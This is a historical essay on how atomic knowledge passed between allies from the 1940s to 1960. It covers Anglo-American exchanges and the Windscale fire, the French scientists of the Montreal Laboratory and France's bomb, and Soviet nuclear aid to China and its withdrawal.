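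In January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement short of a treaty. The United States got all the Congo ore for 1948 and 1949. Britain also gave up its wartime right to consent to any use of the bomb, one of the "embarrassing political provisions" that had been eliminated, according to an American briefing published by the State Department. In return Britain got technical information in nine agreed areas.

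American officials spoke frankly in private about their motives. In the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members of the Combined Policy* (1948), Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett recalled that the United States had opened the talks because it needed raw materials, and said it had achieved its aims "most handsomely".

The McMahon Act was still in force when the talks opened in 1947, but according to State Department minutes, the departments involved had already concluded that there were "considerable areas" in which they could cooperate. They justified the exchange by arguing that it would advance American defence and security. The law had looked absolute in 1946, but the administration found room in it for an exchange once it wanted something from Britain.

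The 1948 reactor visit was part of this exchange, under the heading of natural uranium reactors whose power is "not wasted". The American visitors reported that Britain had a plutonium production programme, apparently for weapons. The British had already told the State Department in March that they were working on weapons. Lovett and his colleagues decided to continue the exchange in the nine areas but not to offer any more.

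Cooperation on intelligence was slower. One of the nine areas was detecting distant nuclear explosions. Thirteen months before the first Soviet test, an American official expressed regret that this work had not yet started, according to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948). The minutes also list Donald Maclean of the British embassy, who was a Soviet spy, as a member of the committee's secretariat.

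Britain's hope of more American help also gave the United States, for a time, some influence over whom Britain told about its atomic work, even though the United States could not take back what Britain already knew. Until the end of 1947, Britain kept its wartime promise not to share information with third countries without American agreement. Gowing (1974), in *Independence Reconsidered*, writes that the British applied this even to information from their own work, because they feared losing any chance of renewed collaboration.

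### Fuchs and the failed bargain of 1949 to 1950

The Soviet test of August 1949 gave Washington a new reason to cooperate, and the agreement on ore was about to expire. The Americans offered to make some of their bombs available to Britain if it ended its own programme. Britain refused to depend on another country for such a weapon. It proposed to stop making its own bombs in return for a full exchange of information and American bombs stored in Britain under British control. This arrangement would have given Britain nuclear weapons well before 1952.

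The police arrested Fuchs on 2 February 1950, and he confessed to having passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. The proposal got no further. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the talks went into "a deep freezer" and did not resume while he was in office.

Fuchs was only partly to blame for the plan's failure. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission and the senators Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg opposed it before his arrest, and Brown thinks a joint programme had little chance even then, because the United States had already got what it wanted from the *modus vivendi*. The arrest gave opponents of exchange an argument that was very hard to answer, and later cases strengthened it. Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked in Canada and at Harwell, disappeared to the Soviet Union in October 1950, and Maclean defected in 1951.

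The uranium trade continued despite all this. The United States agreed to let Britain have 505 long tons from the Springfields stockpile, then 561 tons in 1951 and 500 in 1952. By early 1950 British scientists had most of the wartime knowledge they needed, and Fuchs had done his main calculations for Penney. Britain mainly lost the chance to get bombs and American production experience a couple of years sooner.

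### The Windscale fire

In October 1957 the first Windscale pile caught fire. Operators had to heat the core periodically to release energy stored in the graphite, a procedure called annealing. Penney led the official inquiry, which concluded that during the eighth anneal, on 8 October, operators had applied a second burst of nuclear heating "too soon and too rapidly". Fuel burned inside the pile until Tom Tuohy, the deputy manager, had the core flooded with water, despite some risk of an explosion. Radioactive iodine spread across the countryside, and officials banned milk from nearby farms.

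The cutoff had some part in the accident. With American helium, the British might not have blown air through hot graphite. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the designers built the pile before they knew about annealing, and that it had far too few instruments for the job. Engineers with full access to Hanford would probably have understood irradiated graphite better.

But the Americans had run an air-cooled graphite reactor, so sharing more information might not have changed Britain's choice of air cooling. The British also had seven years to learn how their pile behaved, and Windscale's managers could have written fuller instructions without American help. David Mosey, a safety specialist in the Canadian nuclear industry, found that safety responsibilities at Windscale were unclear and that the written guidance for annealing was a memo of fewer than a hundred words.

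Some warnings came from inside the programme. In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at Harwell, calculated what a fire in a pile would do. Owen, who chaired the design committee, told him that nobody could filter so much air. Even under the McMahon Act, a visit to the United States helped make a British reactor safer. Cockcroft came back from the trip convinced that the chimneys needed filters, but construction was so far along that the builders had to put the filters at the top.

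Historians still disagree about how much the operators were to blame. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) suggests that human error in fighting the fire added to the risk. Arnold concluded that the accident "had become inevitable" and that the government had blamed the staff unfairly. On her account, the cause lay in decisions made years before, and the cutoff shaped some of those decisions. This supports calling the cutoff a contributing condition, but not the claim that the McMahon Act caused the fire.

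Penney reported on 26 October. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full report secret, partly because it might damage a nuclear agreement he had just secured in Washington.

### Why Washington changed its mind

The Hurricane test had not impressed Congress. One member, asked about exchanging information with Britain, said it would be like trading a horse for a rabbit. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration had the law loosened in 1954, but according to Brown, Britain gained few practical benefits, partly because Strauss, by then Eisenhower's adviser on atomic affairs, was less willing to share than the president.

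The two air forces moved toward cooperation faster than the politicians did. The US Air Force gave the British the dimensions and weights of American bombs so that British aircraft could carry them. Holmes (2016), in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*, calls the link between the two services "a lifeline to cooperation". During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States opposed the British and French attack on Egypt, and talks about targets and missiles stopped until early 1957.

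Meanwhile Britain was building a hydrogen bomb. The Cabinet approved the project in July 1954, when the Americans were not sharing their designs. In November 1957, three years and four months after the decision, a test showed that the British had a working thermonuclear design. Another test in April 1958 got most of its yield from fusion.

Washington changed its position after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The launch demonstrated a rocket that could reach the United States. Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower to propose that their countries pool their efforts, then flew to Washington. On 25 October the two leaders issued a Declaration of Common Purpose, in which Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. Congress did so the following summer. Eisenhower signed the amendment on 2 July 1958, the two governments signed the Mutual Defence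 Agreement the next day, and the agreement took effect on 4 August, according to the UK Government's *Agreement for Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (1958).

Historians weigh the causes differently. Brown stresses Sputnik and Macmillan's skill in using it. Others give more credit to the hydrogen bomb, which showed that Britain had something to trade. Eisenhower made his promise two weeks before the first successful British hydrogen bomb test, which is evidence against the bomb as its cause. The bomb could still have influenced Congress, which voted after both tests.

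Sputnik better explains when cooperation resumed, but Britain's own weapons programme better explains why it got so much more than other American allies. Sputnik alarmed all of them, yet the agreements that the United States made within a year with Canada, France, West Germany and others were more restricted than Britain's. The amended law allowed the fullest exchange of weapons information only with a country that had already made substantial progress on its own, and Britain qualified because of the work it had done since 1947.

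Holmes adds a less flattering explanation, that Britain spent years trying to reassure the Americans. After the spy cases, the government introduced closer vetting of civil servants, partly to persuade Washington that American secrets would be safe in London.

The first meeting under the agreement took place in Washington on 27 to 29 August 1958. Eisenhower had limited its scope in advance (Vance (1958), *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower*). Harold Vance, the acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the president that some of the British information "generally paralleled" what the Americans had given them. This is modest evidence that the British had reached some of the same results alone, but it does not cover the fields that the Americans held back for later meetings.

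Britain had wanted this agreement since 1946, but Holmes argues that the country lost its independent deterrent as a result. The strongest evidence is that Britain cancelled its own Blue Streak missile in 1960 and came to rely on American missiles. But it continued to design its own warheads, with access to American research it had lacked for twelve years.

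## 1942 to 1960: The French scientists of the Montreal Laboratory and France's bomb

The Montreal Laboratory, where British scientists designed one of Harwell's first reactors, also employed five French scientists. France was never a party to the wartime atomic agreements, and in 1941 the United States did not even recognise the Free French, General Charles de Gaulle's movement in exile. France therefore gained only the knowledge these five could take home from the partnership.

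Two of the French scientists at the Montreal Laboratory, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, came from the Paris laboratory of Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in 1939 patented early ideas for using chain reactions. Halban was a physicist of Austrian origin, and Kowarski was born in Russia. When France fell in June 1940, Joliot-Curie stayed behind, and the two men took the world's entire stock of heavy water, 186 kilograms in 26 cans, to England, where they continued their research at Cambridge. Delime (2022) describes their exile in *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys 1939-1945*.

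Britain moved the group to Montreal at the end of 1942 to bring it closer to American laboratories and materials. The United States had refused to host it for fear of espionage, according to University Affairs' *Rediscovering a secret science lab* (2021). Halban became director. Kowarski, who had quarrelled bitterly with him, stayed in Cambridge until July 1944.

The other three came through the Free French. Jules Guéron, a chemist, had gone to Britain in 1940 to enlist, and joined the Cambridge group in early 1942. Pierre Auger, who studied cosmic rays, ran the Montreal physics division until the spring of 1944. Bertrand Goldschmidt, once Marie Curie's personal assistant, had lost his post in Paris under Vichy's anti-Jewish laws and reached New York in 1941. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard wanted to hire him for their reactor work, but Washington funded them on condition that they recruit no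 more foreigners. The Free French then offered him to the British, who sent him to Chicago in July 1942 as their representative. Goldschmidt recalls in *Summer 1942 in Chicago* that Fermi and Szilard were amused to find him inside the American project after all.

Delime found that Louis Rapkine, who ran the Free French scientific mission, had arranged Goldschmidt's posting, which older accounts treat as a lucky accident, according to Theatrum Belli's summary of the thesis, *Thèse : Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys (1939-1945)*. Rapkine also got Auger into the Chicago laboratories for several months in 1942, so Goldschmidt and several museum biographies are wrong to say that he was the only Frenchman to work there. The Free French seem to have deliberately placed people where they would learn something useful.

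### Plutonium chemistry and a one-watt reactor

In Chicago, Goldschmidt joined Glenn Seaborg's team, which was looking for a way to extract plutonium from irradiated uranium. About ten small groups shared one large room and tried different methods on amounts of plutonium too small to weigh. Goldschmidt's job was to identify the long-lived radioactive by-products that a plant would have to remove. The team kept secrets even from senior colleagues. When Seaborg announced in August that the team had made the first visible plutonium compound, Edward Teller asked what it was, and Seaborg replied that he was not allowed to say.

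Goldschmidt left in October, after less than four months. On a return visit in February 1943 he helped himself to about four micrograms of plutonium and took it to Montreal. Delime attributes almost everything the Montreal chemists knew about plutonium to Goldschmidt's time with Seaborg, and the rest to experiments on this sample.

The American ban on sharing plutonium chemistry with Montreal, which General Groves confirmed in January 1944, came too late to undo that. John Cockcroft replaced Halban as director in April and refused to stay in Canada unless the laboratory could work on plutonium. In June Goldschmidt assured him that the chemists could manage without new American data, and the two sides compromised. The Americans would send a few irradiated uranium rods from Oak Ridge, and Montreal would work out the chemistry itself.

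Goldschmidt dissolved three rods in nitric acid and isolated six milligrams of plutonium. His group then tested about 200 organic solvents to find one that would extract uranium and plutonium from the acid and leave the by-products behind. About six remained candidates by May 1945, and he based a process on one of them, triglycol dichloride, which the chemists called "trigly". Theatrum Belli counts it as the first workable method from outside the American programme. But Goldschmidt thought it unsuitable for a full-scale factory, and Guéron later called it a "false discovery" because it worked only through a side reaction.

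The Canadians dropped trigly for PUREX, an American process that used another solvent, tributyl phosphate, once the details of PUREX were public. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bertrand Goldschmidt* credits Goldschmidt with helping to develop PUREX in Chicago. Delime's account makes this doubtful, since the process Goldschmidt devised two years later used a different solvent.

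Kowarski learned to build reactors. When he arrived in Montreal, Cockcroft put him in charge of ZEEP, the Zero Energy Experimental Pile. Alan Nunn May, the physicist later exposed as a Soviet spy, had proposed it as a way to find the best arrangement of uranium rods in heavy water before the laboratory built a much larger reactor, NRX. ZEEP would run at one watt, so it needed no cooling system. Kowarski went to Argonne to see the first heavy-water reactor, CP-3, and spent two days with Walter Zinn, who explained how it worked.

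His small team cut across the laboratory's departments and reported to Cockcroft. He recalled with some regret that colleagues saw him as "more of a master builder" than a pure physicist. ZEEP started up on 5 September 1945, eleven months after his formal proposal. It was the first reactor outside the United States, although most of its heavy water was American.

### How Groves tried to keep the knowledge out of France

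The French scientists had sworn to keep the project's secrets. Auger, Guéron and Goldschmidt agreed to break that oath in July 1944, when de Gaulle was due to visit Ottawa. Guéron got three minutes alone with him. He told de Gaulle that the Americans were developing a uranium weapon of extraordinary power, that they should have it within a year, and that France ought to restart its own research as soon as possible. Goldschmidt later wrote that American distrust of the French had contributed to their decision.

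Groves worried most about Joliot-Curie, who had joined the Communist Party. When Guéron visited Paris in October 1944, Groves had an agent follow him. Guéron met Joliot-Curie but, by his own account, did not mention uranium.

Halban's visit a month later caused a crisis because Britain had made conflicting promises to two partners. Britain's 1942 contracts with Halban and Kowarski committed it to sharing patent rights with France, and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, took this to mean sharing the science as well. A year later, in the Quebec Agreement, Britain promised not to tell third parties anything without American consent. Anderson got the American ambassador's approval for the trip, but the ambassador had not consulted Groves.

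Anderson allowed Halban to tell Joliot-Curie that chain reactions worked with heavy water and with graphite, that ordinary water would work if the uranium was enriched, and that reactors made a new fissile element that chemists could separate. Halban was also to stress the engineering difficulties. He later admitted adding details about corrosion, shielding and the effect of radiation on heavy water.

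In January 1945 Groves drew up options for the four French scientists who remained in Canada. Sending them home at once would stop them from learning more, but Joliot-Curie could then question them and the Canadian reactor project would suffer. If Groves kept them in North America on longer contracts, they would be out of Joliot-Curie's reach but would go on learning. They probably already knew more than the United States planned to publish after the war.

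On 20 January Groves recommended that Canada confine all four men and let them communicate with nobody if Joliot-Curie rejected the Allies' terms. He called this "the only way to preserve security", and he was probably right, since nobody could take back what the men had learned. British officials questioned the legal basis for his harsher proposals, and no one ever locked the scientists up. Halban lost his post on 1 April and agreed to stay in North America until January 1946, while the others went on working.

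Groves agreed in December 1945 to let Guéron and Kowarski leave, and Goldschmidt returned to France in 1946. Guéron and Kowarski, who left first, got contradictory instructions about secrecy. In December Cockcroft wrote that they would probably be able to use their knowledge in France. In early January he asked only that they keep it within official circles, and on 31 January he withdrew both letters. They had already left Canada when Anderson reminded them on 5 February of their promise to disclose nothing.

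Kowarski believed Cockcroft wanted France to benefit. Cockcroft had him spend his last weeks reading in the Montreal library, and remarked with a chuckle that Kowarski seemed to have a remarkable memory. He told Kowarski to take no written documents, but added that a pocket diary with a few words to jog the memory hardly counted as one. In late January, when Kowarski stopped in England on his way home, Cockcroft sent him to inspect an ICI factory that made uranium metal. Delime thinks the only purpose of the visit was to inform the French.

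Kowarski told these stories in 1969, and Delime warns that such late recollections can mislead. Guéron's papers contain firmer evidence, a school exercise book from Montreal with more than a hundred pages of data and diagrams on the chemistry of uranium and the wear of metals under radiation. France received written as well as remembered knowledge, despite the ban on documents.

### From Zoé to the Sahara

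De Gaulle's government created the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) on 18 October 1945. Joliot-Curie led its scientific work. Guéron and Goldschmidt shared responsibility for its radiochemistry, and Guéron later became the first director of its research centre at Saclay, near Paris, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Jules Guéron*.

Kowarski directed construction of France's first reactor, Zoé, which started up on 15 December 1948. Like ZEEP, it used heavy water and ran at almost no power. Kowarski had finished ZEEP in eleven months, but Zoé took him almost three years from his return. He already knew how to design such a reactor, so most of the extra time probably went on finding materials and getting a ruined industry to process them while France still had food rationing and frequent power cuts. Of Zoé's five tonnes of heavy water, only twelve litres came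 from the stock that Halban and Kowarski had carried to England.

Some of the knowledge used to build Zoé was older than the Montreal Laboratory. Delime traces the choice of heavy water and the fuel layout to the Paris experiments of 1939, so the exiles were partly bringing home French ideas they had tested abroad.

In November 1949 Goldschmidt's chemists separated France's first plutonium, about a milligram, from the fuel of the Zoé reactor. A bomb needs kilograms, and France had no plant that could produce that much until the second half of the 1950s. Much of what is known about that period comes from a CIA report of November 1959, which the Russian International Affairs Council's *The CIA Declassified Reports on The French Nuclear Weapons Program (1959)* summarises. In 1952 the government adopted a five-year plan to produce plutonium in quantity. Construction of three reactors and an extraction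 plant began in 1954 at Marcoule, near Avignon.

The first reactor, G-1, started up in January 1956. Technical problems kept it below its design power, and workers did not remove the first irradiated fuel until December 1957. The extraction plant began separating plutonium in July 1958 but also had problems, and France did not have plutonium for weapons until the summer of 1959. France exploded its first bomb at Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, on 13 February 1960.

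| Stage | What the scientists brought from the wartime project | What France used for the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Guéron's notes and Kowarski's factory visit | Ore from French mines |
| Reactors | Experience with heavy water | Graphite reactors cooled by gas |
| Plutonium separation | Goldschmidt's trigly process and general chemistry | A PUREX-type plant |
| Enrichment | Little | Nothing; pilot plants came too late |
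| Weapon design | Nothing | Work by French laboratories |

The production plants at Marcoule differed from everything the French had worked on in Montreal. Experience with ZEEP would have helped engineers calculate and control a graphite reactor, but it did not give them a design for one. The extraction plant used tributyl phosphate as its solvent instead of trigly. Its designers could have learned of tributyl phosphate from American publications, since the United States released much of its reactor and reprocessing data in the mid-1950s, notably at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955. French chemists may also have found it through their own trials.

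The Russian International Affairs Council also claims that France had spied on the American programme. Its only evidence is that France had access to data released under Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. France would not have needed to spy to get data that had been released.

### Five scientists and a five-year plan

Theatrum Belli attributes France's nuclear success almost exclusively to the five exiles. The historian Robert Norris, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, more cautiously calls the returning scientists "a foundation stone" of the French programme. But the CIA judged the programme an "almost completely native effort", without the American help that Britain had received.

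The case for crediting the exiles is strongest for Zoé and the first plutonium, because Kowarski and Goldschmidt had each just done nearly the same job in Canada. Even here, the credit does not extend to all five, since Halban had no part in Zoé. In April 1945 Goldschmidt told Joliot-Curie, on behalf of the others, that they did not want to work with Halban, who went to Oxford after the war. Halban returned to France only in 1955, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. Joliot-Curie, who had stayed in France, launched the Zoé project.

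The case for crediting the exiles with the bomb is much weaker. None of them had worked on weapon design, and some of the programme's leaders did not want a bomb. Auger told the British in 1945 that he was against France making one. Joliot-Curie publicly opposed nuclear weapons, and the government removed him around 1950, partly for that and partly because he was a communist.

The dates also suggest that politics and industry set the timing of France's bomb. Guéron, Kowarski and Goldschmidt were all home by the end of 1946, but by the CIA's account the government and the public opposed military use until about 1955. Opinion shifted after plans for a European army collapsed in 1954 and after the Suez crisis of 1956. De Gaulle pressed for an early test when he returned to power in 1958, but the Marcoule reactors were already running or nearly complete, so he could not have hurried the programme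 by much. France tested its bomb within about eight months of having enough plutonium, which suggests that the designers had been waiting for the plant to produce it.

Without the exiles, France would probably have had to wait longer for a reactor, but it is less clear whether this would have delayed the bomb. France had several years before anyone in government wanted a weapon, and by 1955 French scientists could have read much of what Kowarski and Goldschmidt knew. On the other hand, the CEA that ministers were expanding in 1952 already had a working reactor and chemists who had handled plutonium. The ministers might not have paid for Marcoule if the CEA had still been trying to start its first chain reaction.

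Theatrum Belli also argues that the McMahon Act left France better placed than Britain because France had never formally belonged to the project. This is true only in the sense that France had less to lose. Britain started its first reactor sixteen months before France started Zoé, and tested its first bomb more than seven years before France did.

The times Britain and France took to test a bomb are closer if counted from the start of serious work on a weapon. Britain took five years and nine months from its decision in January 1947, with Los Alamos veterans in charge of the design. France took about five years from the start of its military research in the mid-1950s, with nobody from Los Alamos. It had some advantages that Britain had lacked, including the newly published data and a plutonium programme already under way.

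## 1954 to 1960: What the Soviet Union gave China, and how it withdrew

Unlike France, China had formal promises of help. It signed six nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union between 1955 and 1958. In one of them, the Soviet government promised to help China build an atomic bomb.

Joseph Stalin had refused any such help. When a Chinese delegation asked to tour Soviet nuclear sites in 1949, its hosts showed it a film instead. When the nuclear physicist Qian Sanqiang was about to visit Moscow in late 1952, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences advised telling him only about general research, according to Shen Zhihua's *蘇聯對中國研製核武器的幫助與制約* (2004).

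Mao Zedong asked Nikita Khrushchev for help in October 1954. Shen and Xia (2012) write in *Between Aid and Restriction* that the request surprised Khrushchev. He replied that a bomb would cost too much and that Soviet weapons already protected China, but he offered a small research reactor because he wanted Mao's support in the struggle to succeed Stalin.

The offer may have been less improvised than it looked. *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"* (Ichikawa, 2019) quotes an April 1954 letter in which the minister in charge of the nuclear industry and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, proposed sending China a reactor, two particle accelerators, seven tons of heavy water and three or four tons of uranium. They wanted to match the help America was giving Western Europe, and thought the package would put China ahead of France in research equipment.

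| Date | Subject | What the two governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 1955 | Uranium prospecting | Joint surveys in China, with Soviet technology and equipment |
| 27 April 1955 | Nuclear physics | A research reactor and a cyclotron, with fuel and training |
| August 1956 | Uranium mining | China would run its own mines, and Soviet experts would stay |
| 17 August 1956 | Nuclear industry | Soviet help with plants and laboratories |
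| 15 October 1957 | Weapons | Soviet help with a bomb, missiles and the plants behind them |
| 29 September 1958 | Nuclear industry | The size of each project, with most due in 1959 or 1960 |

Until 1957 Soviet officials kept military uses out of the documents. Chinese officials repeatedly told them that China's main purpose was to learn how to make material for a bomb, but the Soviet side did not respond. Chinese leaders had approved a weapons programme on 15 January 1955, five days before the first agreement.

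China also helped found a joint research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, in March 1956, and paid 20 percent of its costs. The physicist Wang Ganchang worked there for more than three years and became a vice director. He recalled that Soviet colleagues explained whatever the Chinese did not know.

### The accord of October 1957

China nearly postponed enrichment, the largest item in its programme. Money was short in January 1957, so Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw advanced weapons, and Song Renqiong, the minister for the nuclear industry, proposed leaving the gaseous diffusion plant to a later five-year plan. In August the Chinese government asked the Soviet Union to stop handing over equipment until the two governments had revised the 1956 agreement.

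By then the Soviet position had changed. In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated rivals who had tried to remove him, and he sent the Politburo member Anastas Mikoyan to explain the dispute to Mao, who backed Khrushchev. Nie asked for help with bombs and missiles that same month, and Ivan Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser in China, replied that he had to wait for instructions. In late July Arkhipov told Nie that Moscow was willing to help.

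Shen and Xia conclude that Khrushchev was repaying Mao, but not everyone accepts their dates. The Wilson Center's *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* puts the decision in the spring of 1957, and Ichikawa dates a secret agreement on the bomb to 15 May, both before the leadership crisis. Shen and Xia's later date seems more likely, since Arkhipov still had no instructions in June.

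Cui and Wang (2025), in *The Soviet Union's understanding and reaction to China's development of atomic bombs*, note that no released document gives Khrushchev's reasons. They think he also expected aid to keep China militarily dependent and to let Moscow control the programme's pace.

Talks began in Moscow on 9 September, and the Soviet side produced a draft within a week. Its chief negotiator told Nie that the Soviet Union had never offered such an agreement before, and even suggested newer models of some products than the Chinese had requested. The Soviet Union refused only one of China's main requests, for data on nuclear-powered submarines. The two governments signed the 22-article accord on 15 October.

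| Promised in the accord | What China received |
|---|---|
| A teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints | Lectures in 1958, but no model or blueprints |
| Equipment for enriching uranium | Most of what the plant at Lanzhou needed |
| Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that feeds the plant | None, so China had to make its own |
| Missiles, and help in copying them | Several types, mostly older ones, with instructors |
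| Design of a test site, and training for a bomb test | Some help before 1960 |

The research reactor promised in 1955 started up on 13 June 1958, and Soviet specialists helped the Chinese obtain a small amount of plutonium from it. According to Soviet participants whom Ichikawa cites, the Soviet Union also sent gaseous diffusion machines and an electromagnetic separator with 250 tons of magnets. The separator had been in use at Kurchatov's institute in Moscow, where workers took it apart for shipping.

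### How many specialists came, and whom they taught

Shen and Xia give three very different figures for the number of Soviet specialists who helped China's nuclear programme. They write that 233 came between July 1955 and the end of 1959 to help design and build nuclear plants. They also cite a Russian source for a figure of 640 who assisted the programme. Yuan Chenglong, a former vice minister, recalled more than 1,000 in the ministry that ran the programme.

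The sources probably differ mainly in whom they count. The lowest figure covers engineering work on the plants, while the higher ones could include geologists, teachers, weapon designers and short-term visitors. In 1958 alone the Soviet Union sent 111 nuclear specialists and 43 geologists.

The figures may also cover different periods. Shen Zhihua's earlier article gives 233 as the number of specialists who left the nuclear industry in the summer of 1960, and Cui and Wang use it in the same way. A count of the people present in one summer would naturally be much lower than a total for five years. But 233 is unlikely to be both the number who came by 1959 and the number who left in 1960, so one of these descriptions is probably wrong.

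The number of Chinese people who learned from the specialists matters more for what China kept. About 260 were trained in nuclear engineering and design, in China or the Soviet Union. That figure is also narrow, because in April 1956 the Communist Party's Central Committee ordered about 10,000 graduates, officials and workers to be transferred or assigned to atomic energy, many of them to study and work under Soviet experts.

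The best-documented teacher was Evgeny Vorobyev, a close aide of Kurchatov, who came to the Institute of Physics in Beijing with about a dozen specialists in May 1957. They trained Chinese staff to work with enriched uranium and plutonium, wrote course materials and supervised experiments on the reactor. Shen and Xia say the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev arrived and 6,000 when he left in November 1959. The 6,000 is more likely to be the institute's whole staff, as Shen Zhihua's earlier article presents it. Even so, the institute had become large enough to train new people itself.

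### What the lecturers could say

In the summer of 1958 designers from Arzamas-16, the main Soviet weapons laboratory, came to China to explain the bomb itself. Nikolai Pavlov, a senior official in the Soviet atomic ministry, told the designers that the Chinese wanted to make a bomb and "we should tell them how to do it". They described a bomb that the Soviet Union had tested in 1951, but each lecturer could discuss only the part he had been responsible for. The 1951 bomb was better than the first Soviet one, which followed American drawings, but Soviet leaders had rejected a proposal to share a more advanced design.

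Evgeny Negin, a senior designer at Arzamas-16, lectured on how the bomb was built. Victor Gavrilov covered the physics of the explosion, and Nikolai Maslov explained how the bomb fitted into its casing. They drew on a blackboard because they had brought no documents, which were due later under the accord. When the Chinese worried that their notes might be incomplete or wrong, the lecturers copied out much of the material for them. China therefore had some of the design in writing a year before Khrushchev decided to withhold the blueprints.

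The group's mission ran from 18 June to 2 August 1958, according to Ichikawa, who draws on a memoir by Negin and a colleague. The Nuclear Museum implies that the group left only after Khrushchev's decision in 1959, but Negin was there, and his dates are more precise. He and his colleague wrote that the mission had "done almost everything", though some "mysteries remained" for the Chinese.

A 1957 report to the Soviet Central Committee described other advisers who had not been told what they could disclose. Fearing punishment, they said little or repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. Vorobyev struggled to answer his colleagues' questions honestly without giving away secrets about nuclear submarines.

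Clearer instructions could be stricter. In autumn 1959 the missile specialist Aleksandr Savel'ev received orders to lecture only on equipment that China already had. If he was unsure, he was to call Moscow on a secure line from the embassy. When he asked about a wider topic, his commander told him not to answer the Chinese at all. A rule like this probably kept some tacit knowledge from the Chinese, as well as a few lecture topics.

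The Soviet Union also held back its best equipment. The first missiles it sent were R-2s, which were based on the German V-2 but improved, and the Soviet army had already retired them. Nie complained that the Soviets wanted China to copy third-rate or outdated weapons and stay well behind. Qian Xuesen, who ran China's missile research, was more positive about the R-2, calling it a teaching tool that would help his country avoid detours.

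Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, whom Shen and Xia quote, found that Soviet help with nuclear technology was similarly uneven. The Soviet Union transferred advanced technology for the research reactor but not for the gaseous diffusion plant and its barriers.

At a lower level, some of the difficulties had little to do with secrecy. The Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends* describes minutes from the autumn of 1957 in which defence officials from both countries discussed the quality of Soviet blueprints, the training of Chinese technicians and who would pay. One Chinese officer said the best solution would be for the Soviets simply to supply a missile that could carry an atomic bomb.

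### The model that stayed in its railcar

Khrushchev may have had doubts about the teaching model within months of the accord. Cui and Wang report that Mikoyan opposed sending it and Nikolai Bulganin, the premier, supported sending it. They say Khrushchev moved towards Mikoyan's view after pushing Bulganin aside in March 1958. But on 24 April Khrushchev wrote to Premier Zhou Enlai that a Soviet commission would deal with the model quickly. The letter is firmer evidence of Soviet policy, though Khrushchev could have been hiding his doubts.

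Relations worsened that summer. In late August China began shelling Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, without telling Moscow beforehand. The United States backed Taiwan, and Khrushchev had to threaten nuclear retaliation to protect China. He was also trying to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests with Washington and London.

A dispute over an American missile strained relations further. On 24 September a Taiwanese aircraft fired a Sidewinder, a new heat-seeking missile, which landed near Wenzhou without exploding. Soviet officers asked to examine it. The Chinese first ignored them and then said they were still studying it. Khrushchev retaliated by holding back data on the Soviet R-12 missile. When China handed over the Sidewinder months later, its infrared sensor was missing, and Soviet engineers could not tell whether the Chinese had lost it or kept it.

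Khrushchev remembered the Sidewinder with particular anger, but the incident did not end the aid at once. The two governments signed their sixth nuclear agreement five days after the missile fell. In October the Soviet side wrote that it would send the bomb model and its documents in November.

Soviet officials had meanwhile found reasons to delay. They asked China to build a special storeroom for the model, then said the finished room was not secure enough. Even after a Soviet security team approved the improvements, nothing arrived. According to a Russian oral history that Shen and Xia cite, the model and its documents had been sitting in two or three sealed railcars for about six months, guarded day and night, with no orders to move. In 1959 a deputy minister telephoned the Central Committee to ask what to do with them.

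Khrushchev called a meeting and decided not to send the model. The Soviet Central Committee explained the decision in a letter dated 20 June 1959, which an embassy official handed to Zhou on 26 June. The committee argued that Western governments might wreck the test ban talks if they learned of the transfer. It added that the delay would do little harm, because China would need at least two more years to produce fissile material and could not use the design data before then. In the meantime, it said, Soviet experts should concentrate on helping China build its nuclear industry, and the two sides could decide later what to do.

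As written, the letter suspended help with weapon design but continued help with the much costlier plants. The Wilson Center's introduction to the minutes calls it a formal cancellation, but Shen and Xia read it as a warning. The letter's wording supports their reading, as does the Soviet government's decision to send six more defence specialists and professors to China that September. Cui and Wang date the formal cancellation to 20 August 1959, when, they say, the Soviets also dismantled a fully assembled bomb prepared for China.

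### How the specialists left

Khrushchev and Mao quarrelled openly in the autumn of 1959. By February 1960 the Chinese embassy in Moscow was reporting that Soviet officials delayed or refused every request connected with nuclear weapons.

By then Soviet officials had begun to worry about knowledge leaving through ordinary scientific visits. A December 1959 report described how Chinese scientists had questioned a visiting Soviet academician about secret subjects while showing him little of their own laboratories. On 16 March 1960 the Central Committee's secretariat approved stricter rules for Soviet scientists working with foreigners. The scientists were not to show foreign experts secret material beyond what an agreement specified. The rules came nearly two years after Negin's lectures and could affect only what China had not yet learned.

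In June the Soviet Union ordered home all its experts at the Institute of Atomic Energy (formerly the Institute of Physics) and stopped supplying research equipment. On 3 July Nie reported to Mao that Soviet officials were delaying or ignoring what they had promised, and that some newly arrived experts were there only as "observers". He recommended that China ask for what the agreements covered but not insist, because he thought repeated requests made China look desperate and encouraged the Soviets to be more controlling.

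Eight specialists at the nuclear design institute in Beijing received orders to leave on 6 July. Two days later the five supervising the installation of equipment at the Lanzhou enrichment plant left. By 23 August every Soviet specialist in China's nuclear industry had gone.

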